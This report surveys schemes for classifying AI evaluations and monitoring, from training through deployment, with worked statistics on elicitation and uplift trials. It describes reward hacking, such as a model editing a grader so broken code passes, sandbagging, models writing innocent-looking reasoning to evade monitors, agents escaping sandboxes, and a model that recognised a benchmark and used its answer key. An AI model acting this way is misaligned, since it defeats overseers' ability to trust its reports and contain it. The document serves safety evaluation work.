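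How to classify the poison result depends on what the testers do next. So far, it is a typical result of the evals paradigm, because somebody attacked the system and found a failure. If the testers turn their 200 conversations into a fixed set and run it on ten other assistants, they are benchmarking. If they vary the length, tone and subject of the conversations separately to find out whether length alone weakens the refusals, they are doing exploratory research. A developer would learn something different from each, and exploratory research would probably be the most useful to whoever has to repair the assistant.

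Of these schemes, the dimension that Burden and colleagues call "motivation" comes closest to the distinction between formative and summative evaluation. Evaluations done for assurance are summative, because their purpose is to judge a system. Those done for understanding are more often formative, because they help improve it. Comparison can serve either purpose, since a training team compares checkpoints and a customer compares products. The categories overlap too much to match one to one, but classifying evaluations by motivation at least requires evaluators to state why they ran the test.

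Burden and colleagues also give examples of the confusion that these classifications are meant to reduce. Developers and regulators use "capability evaluation" to mean a test of whether a system is safe to deploy, while companies that adopt AI use it to mean a test of whether a system can take over a task. The EU's AI Act uses "evaluation" in one article for measuring capabilities and in another for identifying risks. The boundaries of the subject are also unsettled. Burden and colleagues exclude research into the inner workings of models, which Grey and Segerie count as one of the two main ways to evaluate them.

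### Sorting information from systems in use

The poison result came from a planned test. Once people are using an assistant, much of the evidence is unplanned and comes from usage figures, complaints and accidents.

Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, divide this evidence into three groups:

- **Model integration and usage information** shows which companies and industries build on a model and how heavily they use it. It usually comes from the model's host, the company that runs it on its computers. Examples are total volume of use, volume by sector and region, and downtime.
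- **Application usage information** shows what people do with a particular product. It usually comes from the product's developer and includes logs, user feedback and the share of requests that involve tools such as a web browser.
- **Impact and incident information** covers accidents, near misses and effects on society. Sources include incident reports, surveys of affected people and employment statistics.

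Because the groups follow the supply chain, a regulator can use them to work out whom to ask. OpenAI develops and hosts the models behind ChatGPT and also provides the application, so it holds the information in the first two groups. Duolingo Max, a language-learning product, uses OpenAI's GPT-4, so Duolingo and OpenAI each hold part of its usage information. If a safeguard failed in long conversations inside such a product, the product's developer would hold the conversations. The host would process them too, but its customers may expect it not to read them. If somebody ran an open-weight model on a private computer, probably no company would have the information.

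Stein and colleagues would file the failure under application usage if it came from logs or user feedback, and under incidents if someone was poisoned or nearly poisoned. They argue that the groups are much more useful when connected. Three reports of poison instructions could be alarming or trivial, depending on how many long conversations people have with the product. Their scheme covers only information from use, so it would leave out the testers' 200 conversations if these took place before release.

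The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts monitoring by the question it should answer. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, the NIST publication numbered AI 800-4, derived six categories from three workshops and a review of 87 papers:

- **Functionality:** does the system still work as intended?
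- **Operational:** does its infrastructure provide a consistent service?
- **Human factors:** is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good?
- **Security:** where could attackers or misusers exploit it?
- **Compliance:** does it follow the relevant laws, standards and guidelines?
- **Large-scale impacts:** does it promote human flourishing?

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap, and the poison result could fall into several of them. It is a security matter if users wear the assistant down on purpose, and also a functionality matter if the safeguard worked until last month's update. It concerns human factors if a curious user drifts into the subject without trying to get around the safeguard, and compliance if the law requires the safeguard. A company that counts problems by category needs a rule for such cases, or its counts will mostly depend on who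 classified each problem.

The two schemes also draw their boundaries differently. Rao and colleagues count a system as "post-deployment" once it is at least partly in operation, which includes use by staff and a limited release. They measure the system and the parts that interact with it directly, and leave out adoption and economic trends. Their "large-scale impacts" are therefore system properties with wide consequences, while Stein and colleagues include changes in society, such as in employment or income inequality.

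The NIST categories have already helped somewhat in finding neglected subjects. Human factors made up a larger share of what workshop participants discussed than of the published research, which dealt more with security. Both covered operational and compliance monitoring less. Rao and colleagues suggest that human factors may be underexplored. They also list the purpose of monitoring as an open question, so the categories don't establish who should use the answers or for what.

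### Sorting evidence by its part in a risk decision

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, this chapter matters only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The chairs of the drafting groups had about 5 to 15 in mind, as they wrote in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text. For each serious risk, the chapter requires a developer to work with five kinds of evidence or analysis:

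- **Model-independent information** is what people can learn about a risk without testing this model, for instance from scientific literature and past incidents.
- **Model evaluations** are tests of the model itself.
- **Risk modelling** traces how the model could lead to harm, step by step.
- **Risk estimation** gives the likelihood and severity of that harm.
- **Post-market monitoring** gathers evidence once the model is on the market.

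Two of these five categories, risk modelling and risk estimation, are ways of reasoning from evidence that the developer gathers under the other three. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, risk modelling should inform the design of the tests, and monitoring should feed back into the analysis.

The testers' result is a model evaluation. Thirty failures in 100 staged conversations doesn't mean a 30% chance of harm, because the risk also depends on how many people want to poison somebody, how many of them would keep up a conversation for fifty messages, and whether the instructions add anything to what a library already offers. Under this scheme, the developer has to combine the test result with these factors, using model-independent information for some of them, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. None of the other seven schemes has a category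 for this step.

Under the chapter, developers should assess risk throughout a model's life, with lighter tests and a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. But post-market monitoring starts only when the model goes on the market, and staff may have used it for months before that. Evidence from that use can reach the analysis only through the lighter tests or reports of serious incidents.

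Ziosi and colleagues similarly arrange open problems by the steps of risk management: planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation. Within analysis, they distinguish between information from inside an organisation and information gathered outside it. They left out monitoring to keep the paper manageable, so their arrangement would suit the testers' result better than a report from a user.

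### The schemes compared

The table uses the three periods of this report.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Stages covered | Does it state a purpose? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Safety tests, by method and objective | Before and during | Yes, for each main objective | Propensities as an objective; evidence from general use |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Evaluations, by how much context they take in | All, without dividing them | Only in general terms | When to run each evaluation |
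| Grey and Segerie | Properties, techniques and decision frameworks | Mostly before and during | Yes, through the frameworks | A property for safeguards against human misuse |
| Burden and colleagues | Research papers, by goals, methods and culture | All, without dividing them | Yes: comparison, understanding or assurance | Research into models' inner workings |
| Carro and colleagues | The elements of one test | Any stage with a planned test | Yes, as an item to fill in | Effects in real use |
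| Stein and colleagues | Information from use, by supply chain | Mostly after | In general terms: to manage risk | Tests before release |
| Rao and colleagues | Monitoring, by question | During and after | In part; "why monitor?" remains open | Tests before use; adoption and economic trends |
| Samwald and colleagues | Evidence and analysis, by part in a risk decision | All, with market release as the dividing line | Yes: to decide whether a risk is acceptable | Faults that pose no "systemic" risk |

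None of these classifications has a category for formative or summative evaluation, although several come close. They also all lack a separate category for evidence from a developer's own staff, which is a serious omission.

### A matrix of stages and kinds of information

The matrix below is this report's own synthesis. It borrows from the published schemes, but their authors have not endorsed it. Each mark shows whether the information mostly helps people improve the model, its safeguards or the test plan ("mainly formative") or judge the model or its effects ("mainly summative").

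| Kind of information | Before deployment | During deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Both: scores guide training and show whether the model has reached a threshold | Mainly summative: tests with the tools outsiders will have, before access widens | Mainly summative: new tests show whether the release decision still holds |
| Propensities | Both: examples of bad behaviour guide training, and their frequency bears on internal use | Both: records of staff use show what to fix and whether to admit outsiders | Mainly formative: logs and complaints show habits to correct |
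| Safeguards | Both: attacks expose weak filters, and monitoring software must pass a test before staff use | Mainly summative: outsiders attack the protections that the public will rely on | Mainly formative: new attacks show what to repair |
| Effects on users | Mainly formative: small trials reveal answers that mislead people | Mainly summative: uplift studies inform general release | Both: over-reliance is a fault to reduce and a harm for regulators to weigh |
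| Amount and type of use | Mainly formative: expected uses shape the test plan | Mainly formative: real tasks show what the tests missed | Both: usage shows where to look and supplies the denominator for incident rates |
| Incidents and near misses | Both: an escape from a test environment calls for repairs and may stop training | Both: an incident among staff leads to fixes and may delay release | Both: an incident may call for a repair, tighter access or withdrawal |
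| Running of the system and its controls | Mainly summative: staff use should wait until monitoring works and somebody reads the alerts | Mainly formative: missed alerts show what to reorganise | Both: gaps in the logs need repair and may break a legal duty |
| Wider effects on society | Mainly formative: forecasts suggest what to measure | Mainly summative: baseline figures allow a later comparison | Mainly summative: changes in work or public trust inform governments |

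Risk modelling and risk estimation have no row because they combine information from several rows. Model-independent information mostly belongs in the first column, under expected use, past incidents and wider effects.

The row for running the system corresponds to the operational and compliance categories in the NIST scheme and to the "process" part of Stufflebeam's model.

The poison result belongs in the row for safeguards, and its use depends on the column. If testers find the weakness before staff use the assistant, the training team will want the transcripts to make the refusals hold for longer. During a limited release, the result is a reason to postpone general release, and the developer needs new conversations to check any repair. After general release, the developer should fix the safeguard and, as far as privacy rules allow, search for real conversations in which the same thing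 happened. Any it finds also belong in the row for incidents.

Several of the marks are debatable. A weakness in a safeguard after release is marked "mainly formative" on the assumption that developers can usually repair it while the service runs, but a severe enough weakness could justify withdrawal. Each mark also describes only the information's usual purpose. If the training team has already tuned the assistant on the conversations used to produce a score, that score is unfit for judging the assistant, whatever its mark.

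Some cells are more urgent than others because some information can't be collected later. A developer that wants to know whether its assistant changed how students write needs samples of student writing from before most students had it. The period in the middle column is the last chance to collect them, and developers can easily miss it because nothing has gone wrong yet.

For an open-weight release, much of the matrix's last column can't be filled in. The developer can still retest its own copy and read about incidents, but it has no logs from other people's computers. It has to get the information that would normally come from use through tests and limited trials before release, or go without it.

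### Which scheme to use

Which classification to use depends on the task. A developer designing tests for a new model could start with the Frontier Model Forum's objectives and add propensities. Somebody reviewing that plan for gaps would get more from Weidinger and colleagues' layers, since a plan can cover every Forum objective and still omit the effect on ordinary users. Stein and colleagues' groups suit a regulator writing to several companies in a supply chain, and the six NIST categories suit a company dividing the monitoring of its own product among teams. For deciding whether a risk is acceptable, the European code has the clearest account of how to use test results.

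The paradigms of Burden and colleagues are more useful for interpreting other people's tests than for planning new ones. For instance, they help a reader notice that a paper with an impressive average score comes from a tradition in which researchers rarely examine worst cases.

Combining schemes is usually better than seeking a perfect one, because their categories describe different things. Most teams probably need only a cell in the matrix and the seven elements of Carro and colleagues. The cell shows when the information arose and who needs it, and the elements show what the testers did. More labels take time to apply, and people in a hurry apply them inconsistently.

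Translating between schemes is riskier. Suppose one company reports that its assistant passed its "capability evaluations", using the term as Weidinger and colleagues do, to cover a model together with its filters. A second company uses the term only for what a model can do without safeguards. A regulator that groups both reports together will compare a protected system with an unprotected model. Relabeling the results won't fix this, because the regulator needs a description of each evaluation, including whether the filters were on and how long the conversations lasted.

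## What to measure while a model is being trained

During training, a developer can still change almost everything about a model, including its data, its practice tasks and how tightly the computers around it are sealed off. Most measurements at this stage are therefore formative, except those used to decide whether the run may continue.

### Forecasting from loss

Developers can measure a language model's "loss" before the model can do anything useful. During pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next "token", a word or piece of a word. Loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and "perplexity" is e raised to the loss. Lower is better for both. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of about 40% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.76 to about 47%.

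Loss usually falls smoothly as developers use more computing power, so they can forecast it from small runs. Suppose runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power reach losses of 1.20, 1.00 and 0.90. Each tenfold increase halves the distance to a floor of 0.80, so a run with 1,000 units should end at about 0.85. If the real run reaches that loss halfway through, the model is stronger than planned, and the team should run its tests earlier.

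It is much harder to forecast what a model with a given loss will be able to do. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for perplexity as a common measure of progress, and OpenAI, where he is chief scientist, published its own figures. On its main evaluation set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, but that OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them. A developer can therefore use loss to decide when to test more thoroughly, but not to decide which new abilities to test for.

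Pachocki also wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they can monitor models better. Perplexity has weaknesses for this purpose. Developers use different data, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) notes that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity. The AI commentator Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's graph, although they are almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training, and a developer watching only perplexity would have missed it. Unexpectedly low perplexity is a good reason to start fuller tests, but developers shouldn't skip them just because perplexity is as expected.

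### Comparing a checkpoint with earlier models

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an April 2025 report on practices among the Forum's member companies, describes three types of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with one the developer has already assessed. A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular ability that experts believe an attacker would need to cause severe harm, such as the practical laboratory skill needed to make a biological weapon. In a threat simulation, people or models attempt a long stretch of an attack under safe conditions, for instance in an uplift study with novices.

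Most testing during training consists of relative assessments, because they take days, while bottleneck assessments take up to a couple of weeks. Threat simulations need so many resources that the Forum suggests running them periodically instead of for every model.

A comparison can support a conclusion about risk in two ways. If the developer judged an earlier model safe without safeguards, and the new one is less capable on tests that track the dangerous ability, the new one is probably safe too. Or the new model may be about as capable as one that particular safeguards made safe, in which case the same safeguards should be enough. Several assumptions have to hold:

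- Both models get the same kinds of prompts and tools.
- A low score comes from inability, and not from refusal or deliberate underperformance ("sandbagging").
- The new model has no new kind of ability, such as operating a computer, that the old tests would miss.
- The models are at comparable stages of development.

Comparing a half-trained checkpoint with a finished model is misleading, because the finished model has had far more post-training. A team that keeps checkpoints of each model can compare it more fairly with its successor at the same stage of training.

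When a frontier model beats every earlier model, as it often does, comparing it with them cannot show that it is safe. The Forum advises considering how far the model is from a threshold and how well benchmark scores predict real ability. A modest gain may not matter if the model is far below the threshold, but even a small gain could matter a great deal if it is close. The Forum would rather test too many models than miss a dangerous one.

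Comparisons with earlier models also work for propensities. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release and hopes to run further RL on the same base model. If the earlier model was unacceptable, matching it doesn't show that the new one is acceptable, but a decline is useful information whatever the starting point.

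Test questions that have leaked into the training data distort any such comparison. A developer can search the data for long runs of words that match the test, though this misses paraphrases and translations. Suppose the search finds 40 of 200 questions, and a checkpoint answers 90% of those correctly but only 60% of the others. Leakage could explain the 30-point gap, or the 40 questions may be easy ones that people like to repost. If an earlier model that never saw any of the questions had a gap of 15 points, leakage probably accounts for about half of the 30 points. The team can still remove matching text from data that the model has not yet trained on.

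### Which runs to test, and how early

Large developers start many training runs and can't examine them all. The Forum describes a first screen based on the amount of computation, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences. Research and safety teams then look for features that often bring large advances: a planned flagship product, a major improvement in the training method, or new kinds of input. Models expected to remain well below the frontier usually don't get the full assessment.

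When to test depends on who could cause the harm. Criminals with few resources generally need access to a released model, so tests for that kind of misuse can wait until closer to release. Some abilities are dangerous earlier, because a model that acts autonomously could do damage from inside a test environment, a deceptive model could spoil the tests, and a well-equipped attacker could steal the weights during training.

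During the run, automated tests that take little compute give early signs that a model is departing from the pattern of previous ones. Some developers give partial credit on tasks that are still too hard for the model to finish, because counting only full success would give the same score to a model that completes six of ten steps and one that completes none. An unexpectedly low score also deserves investigation, because the test may be broken or the model may be deliberately underperforming.

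### Reporting the parts of a dangerous ability

In *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, Pistillo and Stix (2024) propose breaking each dangerous capability into precursor components and sorting these into zones by how close they are to a red line. Developers would tell government AI safety institutes about a component as soon as internal tests revealed it. The institutes would share the information with their counterparts abroad and protect it more strictly as the capability moved towards the red line.

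This table shows how zones could trigger action when the capability is breaking into a well-defended company network without human help. The zones and responses are invented for illustration and are not Pistillo and Stix's own.

| Zone | What a checkpoint can do | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Distant | Find known flaws in practice software | Record the result and test again on schedule |
| Nearer | Exploit those flaws, with hints from a person | Inform the institute and test with more elicitation |
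| Close | Take over a lightly defended practice network alone | Pause the run until the team has tested its containment against this checkpoint |
| Red line | Take over a well-defended practice network alone | Keep the run stopped until the safeguards promised for this level work |

This would let someone outside the company learn of a danger while there was still time to prepare. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers not yet at the frontier, similarly sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones.

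Zones give early warning only if experts have identified the right components and models acquire them one at a time. OpenAI's experience with mathematics gives reason to doubt the second condition, because once it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, answers to long-standing problems arrived one after another. A cyber capability that developed as abruptly could pass through two zones between tests. Zones are still useful because a jump of two zones is alarming and easy to report, but they cannot replace a safety margin.

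### Training tasks that reward the wrong thing

In reinforcement learning, a model sometimes earns a reward without doing what the developer wanted. This is called reward hacking. For example, a model asked to repair a program may edit the automatic check so that the broken program passes. If this happens in 0.1% of 10 million attempts, training has rewarded the behavior 10,000 times.

For each kind of exploit, the team should record how often it occurs, which flaw makes it possible and whether it earned a reward. The team should also check whether the checkpoint cheats on new tasks whose graders are sound. If the checkpoint does, the model has learned to cheat more generally, so repairing the original task will not be enough.

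The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's remedies. AI agents and people review the training tasks, and developers adjust the graders to penalise exploits. Developers also track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and block further progress when the rate reaches preset levels. Automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning, because if rewards depended on it, the model could learn to write innocent-looking reasoning and cheat anyway.

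This makes a falling count of detected exploits ambiguous, because the model may have stopped cheating or become harder to catch. OpenAI therefore also evaluates how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions during training, which it calls "monitorability". A team can measure this by planting flaws in some tasks, using the results to identify which attempts exploited them, and counting how many of those attempts the monitor caught.

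### Evidence for continuing a run

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally this would be a "safety case", a complete, evidence-based argument that a risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that anyone can yet make equally rigorous arguments about AI.

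The evidence concerns three things:

- **Alignment:** the team has reviewed the training tasks and graders, studied earlier runs, and measured the model's behaviour, including under worst-case conditions.
- **Containment:** the team has used checkpoints from frontier runs to attack the sandboxes and the surrounding systems, and has closed the gaps it found.
- **Monitoring:** live monitors catch nearly all known kinds of misbehaviour, and a run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

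In the review that 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, may invalidate the argument, OpenAI is to pause every run that relies on it.

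A review at the end of training would come too late because the training run is itself a source of risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) explained that developing and testing models internally becomes more dangerous as they become more capable. A model in reinforcement learning may spend weeks writing and running code. In September 2026, an agent that was still in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. Problems found late are also harder to fix, because by then the run may have rewarded a bad habit thousands of times.

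OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computation being monitored. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

The guidelines cover RL but not pre-training, the stage that Pachocki's perplexity limits would address. Company executives hold all the vetoes, although Zvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI has since agreed to give outside assessors access to some checkpoints. Zvi also objects that the guidelines do not count blocked attempts at misbehaviour as incidents. His objection seems right, particularly for training. A blocked escape shows that the containment worked but also that the model tried to escape, and an argument that relies on alignment needs to account for that attempt.

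### How a checkpoint can look safe when it isn't

All of this depends on how hard the testers try. Suppose a developer has promised to act when a model can solve 50% of 100 hacking tasks. The developer gives each checkpoint a quick test, with a plain prompt and one attempt per task. The last column shows what testers would have found with a full effort.

| Checkpoint | Quick test | Full elicitation |
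|---|---|---|
| First | 15% | 25% |
| Second | 17% | 38% |
| Third | 18% | 52% |

The third checkpoint has crossed the threshold, although on the quick test progress has almost stopped and the score is 32 points too low. The checkpoint refused 25 of the 100 tasks in that test, and a version trained to refuse less solves 10 of those, which brings the score to 28%. Better prompts and a tool for running code raise it to 39%, and allowing ten attempts per task raises it to 52%. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can usually tell when a break-in has worked. A model that solves a task in 5% of single attempts will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time.

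A developer that trusts the 18% might keep ordinary containment for another six weeks of training. Adding a fixed correction does not solve the problem, because a more capable model can make better use of tools. Full elicitation added 10 points to the first checkpoint's score, so the team might estimate 28% for the third, but the gap has grown to 34 points. The Forum allows for estimating the gain from previous assessments when a model is an incremental improvement, and calls for more experiments after a larger jump. But the jump may have looked small because the test was weak.

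### How often to test and how much margin to leave

A sensible compromise is to run quick tests on many checkpoints and full elicitation on a few. Developers should run the full tests before any decision to continue a large run, and whenever the loss or a quick score departs from its forecast. They should use a version of the checkpoint that refuses less, and put in as much effort as a realistic attacker could. Very early checkpoints are rarely worth testing this thoroughly, since a model may do badly on a benchmark only because it hasn't yet learned to follow instructions.

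Zvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* quotes an early OpenAI pledge to test at every doubling of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for more efficient methods. This schedule puts most of the tests near the start. If a run lasts 64 days at a steady rate and the first test comes after one day, the last two come on days 32 and 64, so half the run passes without a test. It is safer to also set a maximum number of days between tests, and to give reinforcement learning its own schedule, because a little extra computation at that stage can change a model's behaviour considerably.

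The margin below a threshold has to cover measurement error and any gains that come after the latest test. With 100 tasks, the measurement error is about 9 points either way. Suppose the team also expects scores to rise by 6 points before the next test, and outsiders to gain another 8 within months through better prompts and tools. For a threshold of 50%, the team should then act at 50 − 9 − 6 − 8 = 27%, even if the scores are fully elicited. Testing twice as often would halve the allowance for growth and raise that level to 30%. Using 400 tasks would instead halve the measurement error and raise the level from 27% to about 31%, which is probably the easier improvement if the tasks are automated. Neither change would help the developer in the table if it kept using the quick test, because its third score of 18% is below all of these levels.

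## What to know before a model is put to use

When training ends, the developer has to decide who may use the model and what protections it needs. Developers should first measure the worst the model could do with its safeguards off, because that determines how strong the safeguards must be. They then need to know how much the model helps real people, what it tends to do when nobody asks for harm, how well the safeguards hold, and how much risk remains.

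Anthropic's release of November 2026 shows why these questions need separate answers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, but organisations have to apply for Mythos. A test of the underlying model's capabilities applies to both products, but a test of Fable's filters is no evidence about Mythos, where Anthropic relies more on choosing its customers.

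### The upper limit of dangerous capability

A capability test should begin with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and how. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), which uses cybersecurity as its example, starts the evaluation process with the step from threat model to test design. If the worry is that a small criminal group could shut down a hospital's network, the test should cover the steps of such an attack that the group could not manage alone. A quiz on security terms is easier to run, but a model could pass it and still be of little use to the group.

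Testers then switch off the filters and try to elicit the model's full capabilities, often using a helpful-only version. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes one such test, in which a version with reduced safety training planned and ran a simulated covert influence campaign. This version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1.

A test result changes the deployment decision when it crosses a threshold. Anthropic distinguishes between CB-1, the ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2, the ability to help make novel ones. It treats Opus 5.5 as having reached only CB-1. In tests of these abilities, the model differed little from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged to rule out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as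 Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

A judgement that a model has not crossed a threshold is hard to check unless the developer has said beforehand what would reverse it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raises this problem in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, asking what biology result would have put Mythos 5.2 over the threshold. Before testing, developers could name the weaknesses that would keep a model below the threshold and state how many it would have to overcome to cross it.

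Even full elicitation can miss an ability if the model is sandbagging. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that people could instruct a model to underperform on dangerous tasks, or that a model could do so on its own, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. A high score can also mislead, for example if a hacking test uses a practice network with no staff watching for intruders.

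Testing with safeguards off also carries risks. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic, after incidents of its own, temporarily stopped many tests that give models internet access and added live monitoring to web-search tests that need a connection. These precautions are sensible, but if attackers will have internet access and the tested model did not, the result is no longer an upper limit.

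### What ten attempts at a network attack can tell

The UK's AI Security Institute tests whether models can carry out an entire attack on a simulated network. It reported 3 completed runs out of 10 in April 2026 and 6 out of 10 in May. With only ten runs behind each result, the true success rates could be far from 30% and 60%.

An exact 95% interval shows how uncertain a measured success rate is. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 6.7% to about 65%. The lower end is the true rate at which three or more successes would happen only 2.5% of the time. At that rate, the chances of zero, one and two successes are about 50%, 36% and 11.5%, which add up to 97.5% and leave 2.5% for three or more. The upper end is the true rate at which three or fewer successes would happen 2.5% of the time. The same method gives the other rows.

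| Completed runs | Exact 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% |

A single success in ten runs is enough to show that a model can complete the attack under the tested conditions. If a developer has promised to act as soon as a model does so, the April result is enough to trigger that promise. If the promise applies only to a model that succeeds at least half the time, neither result shows whether the model meets that threshold.

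The twenty runs are also only weak evidence that ability rose between April and May, though the rise may well be real. If the true rate had been the same both times, a gap of at least three runs in either direction would still appear about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts).

The width of the interval matters a lot when an attacker can try again. Five independent attempts would give about a 30% chance of at least one success if the true rate were 7%, and more than a 99% chance if it were 65%. Ten failures in ten runs would be no more conclusive, because a model that succeeds one time in ten would produce that result about 35% of the time.

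More runs would narrow the interval, but only for the practice network tested. They can't show how the model would do on a network with different software or against alert defenders. When each run is expensive, it is probably better to spread the runs over several networks. It is probably also better to record how many steps the model completed in each, because a model that always fails at the last step of an attack is much more worrying than one that never gets in.

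### How much the model helps real people

A model that can answer hard laboratory questions may still be little help to someone with no laboratory experience. Uplift studies measure that help directly by comparing people who use the model with people who don't, ideally assigned at random. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* recommends considering marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds beyond what people can already do, for instance with a web search. Both groups should therefore have internet access.

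*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by Hong and colleagues in February 2026, reports the main trial of this kind in biology. The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the group with models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

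These percentages represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points fewer completions with a model to about 7 points more. The result is therefore consistent with models making novices somewhat less successful, but also with models doubling their success rate. If models doubled it, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would miss the effect about seven times in ten. To detect a doubling four times in five, the researchers would have needed roughly 320 people in each group.

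Results for the individual tasks are more informative, because far more people completed at least one of them. Hong and colleagues pooled these results and estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, is consistent with a slight hindrance, no effect, or a large benefit. These results suggest that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists, though they may have helped somewhat.

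This is useful evidence about mid-2025 models, but it isn't conclusive about later ones. Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 at CB-1 more than a year after the trial's models came out, and a similar new trial would take months to run and publish. People have also had more practice using models since then. The trial's participants were novices, so it provides little evidence about trained biologists, who might need help with only one difficult step.

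A developer about to release a model will therefore rarely have a large, current uplift study. It can use an older trial to learn how well test scores translate into practical help, then measure how much better the new model does on the same tests. If the new model is far better at the steps where novices in the older trial got stuck, that trial offers little reassurance. A clear rise in completed tasks would be a reason to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access.

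### What the model tends to do

To test propensities in agents, Anthropic designs simulated deployments in which a failure would plausibly be harmful and runs them with Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long exchanges. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes scenarios that imitate a model helping with safety research inside an AI company. These scenarios bear directly on whether to allow internal use, because a model that subtly damaged such research could make later models less safe.

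The way a test is set up can greatly change its result. Anthropic's Siren test gives an agent a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and leaves something useful just outside it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that, across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models looked, reached or tried to reach outside the sandbox 21% to 32% of the time. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

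The relevant figure depends on how people will use the agent. A company that writes the rules into every session can reasonably rely on the lower figure if it tests its own wording. A developer that offers the agent to the public can't, because many customers will give the agent a task without any rules.

Failure rates also depend on how failure is defined. Siren's rate for "going rogue", presumably a stricter measure, was 25.8% for Mythos 5 and between 0.6% and 1.6% for the newest models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) covers more than 1,800 weakened-sandbox scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

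Mythos 5.2 is clearly much better than Mythos 5 on these tests. One of Siren's developers thinks extra training against breaking rules could be a main reason. If so, the improvement might be narrower than it looks, because a model can learn to leave sandboxes alone without becoming more careful about, say, deleting a colleague's files. Before relying on the improvement, a developer should test for kinds of rule-breaking that the training didn't cover.

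### When a model recognises the test

All of this assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use, but there is now good evidence that it sometimes doesn't. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the main cases. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research. It inferred from their unusual form that they came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the answer key and used it.

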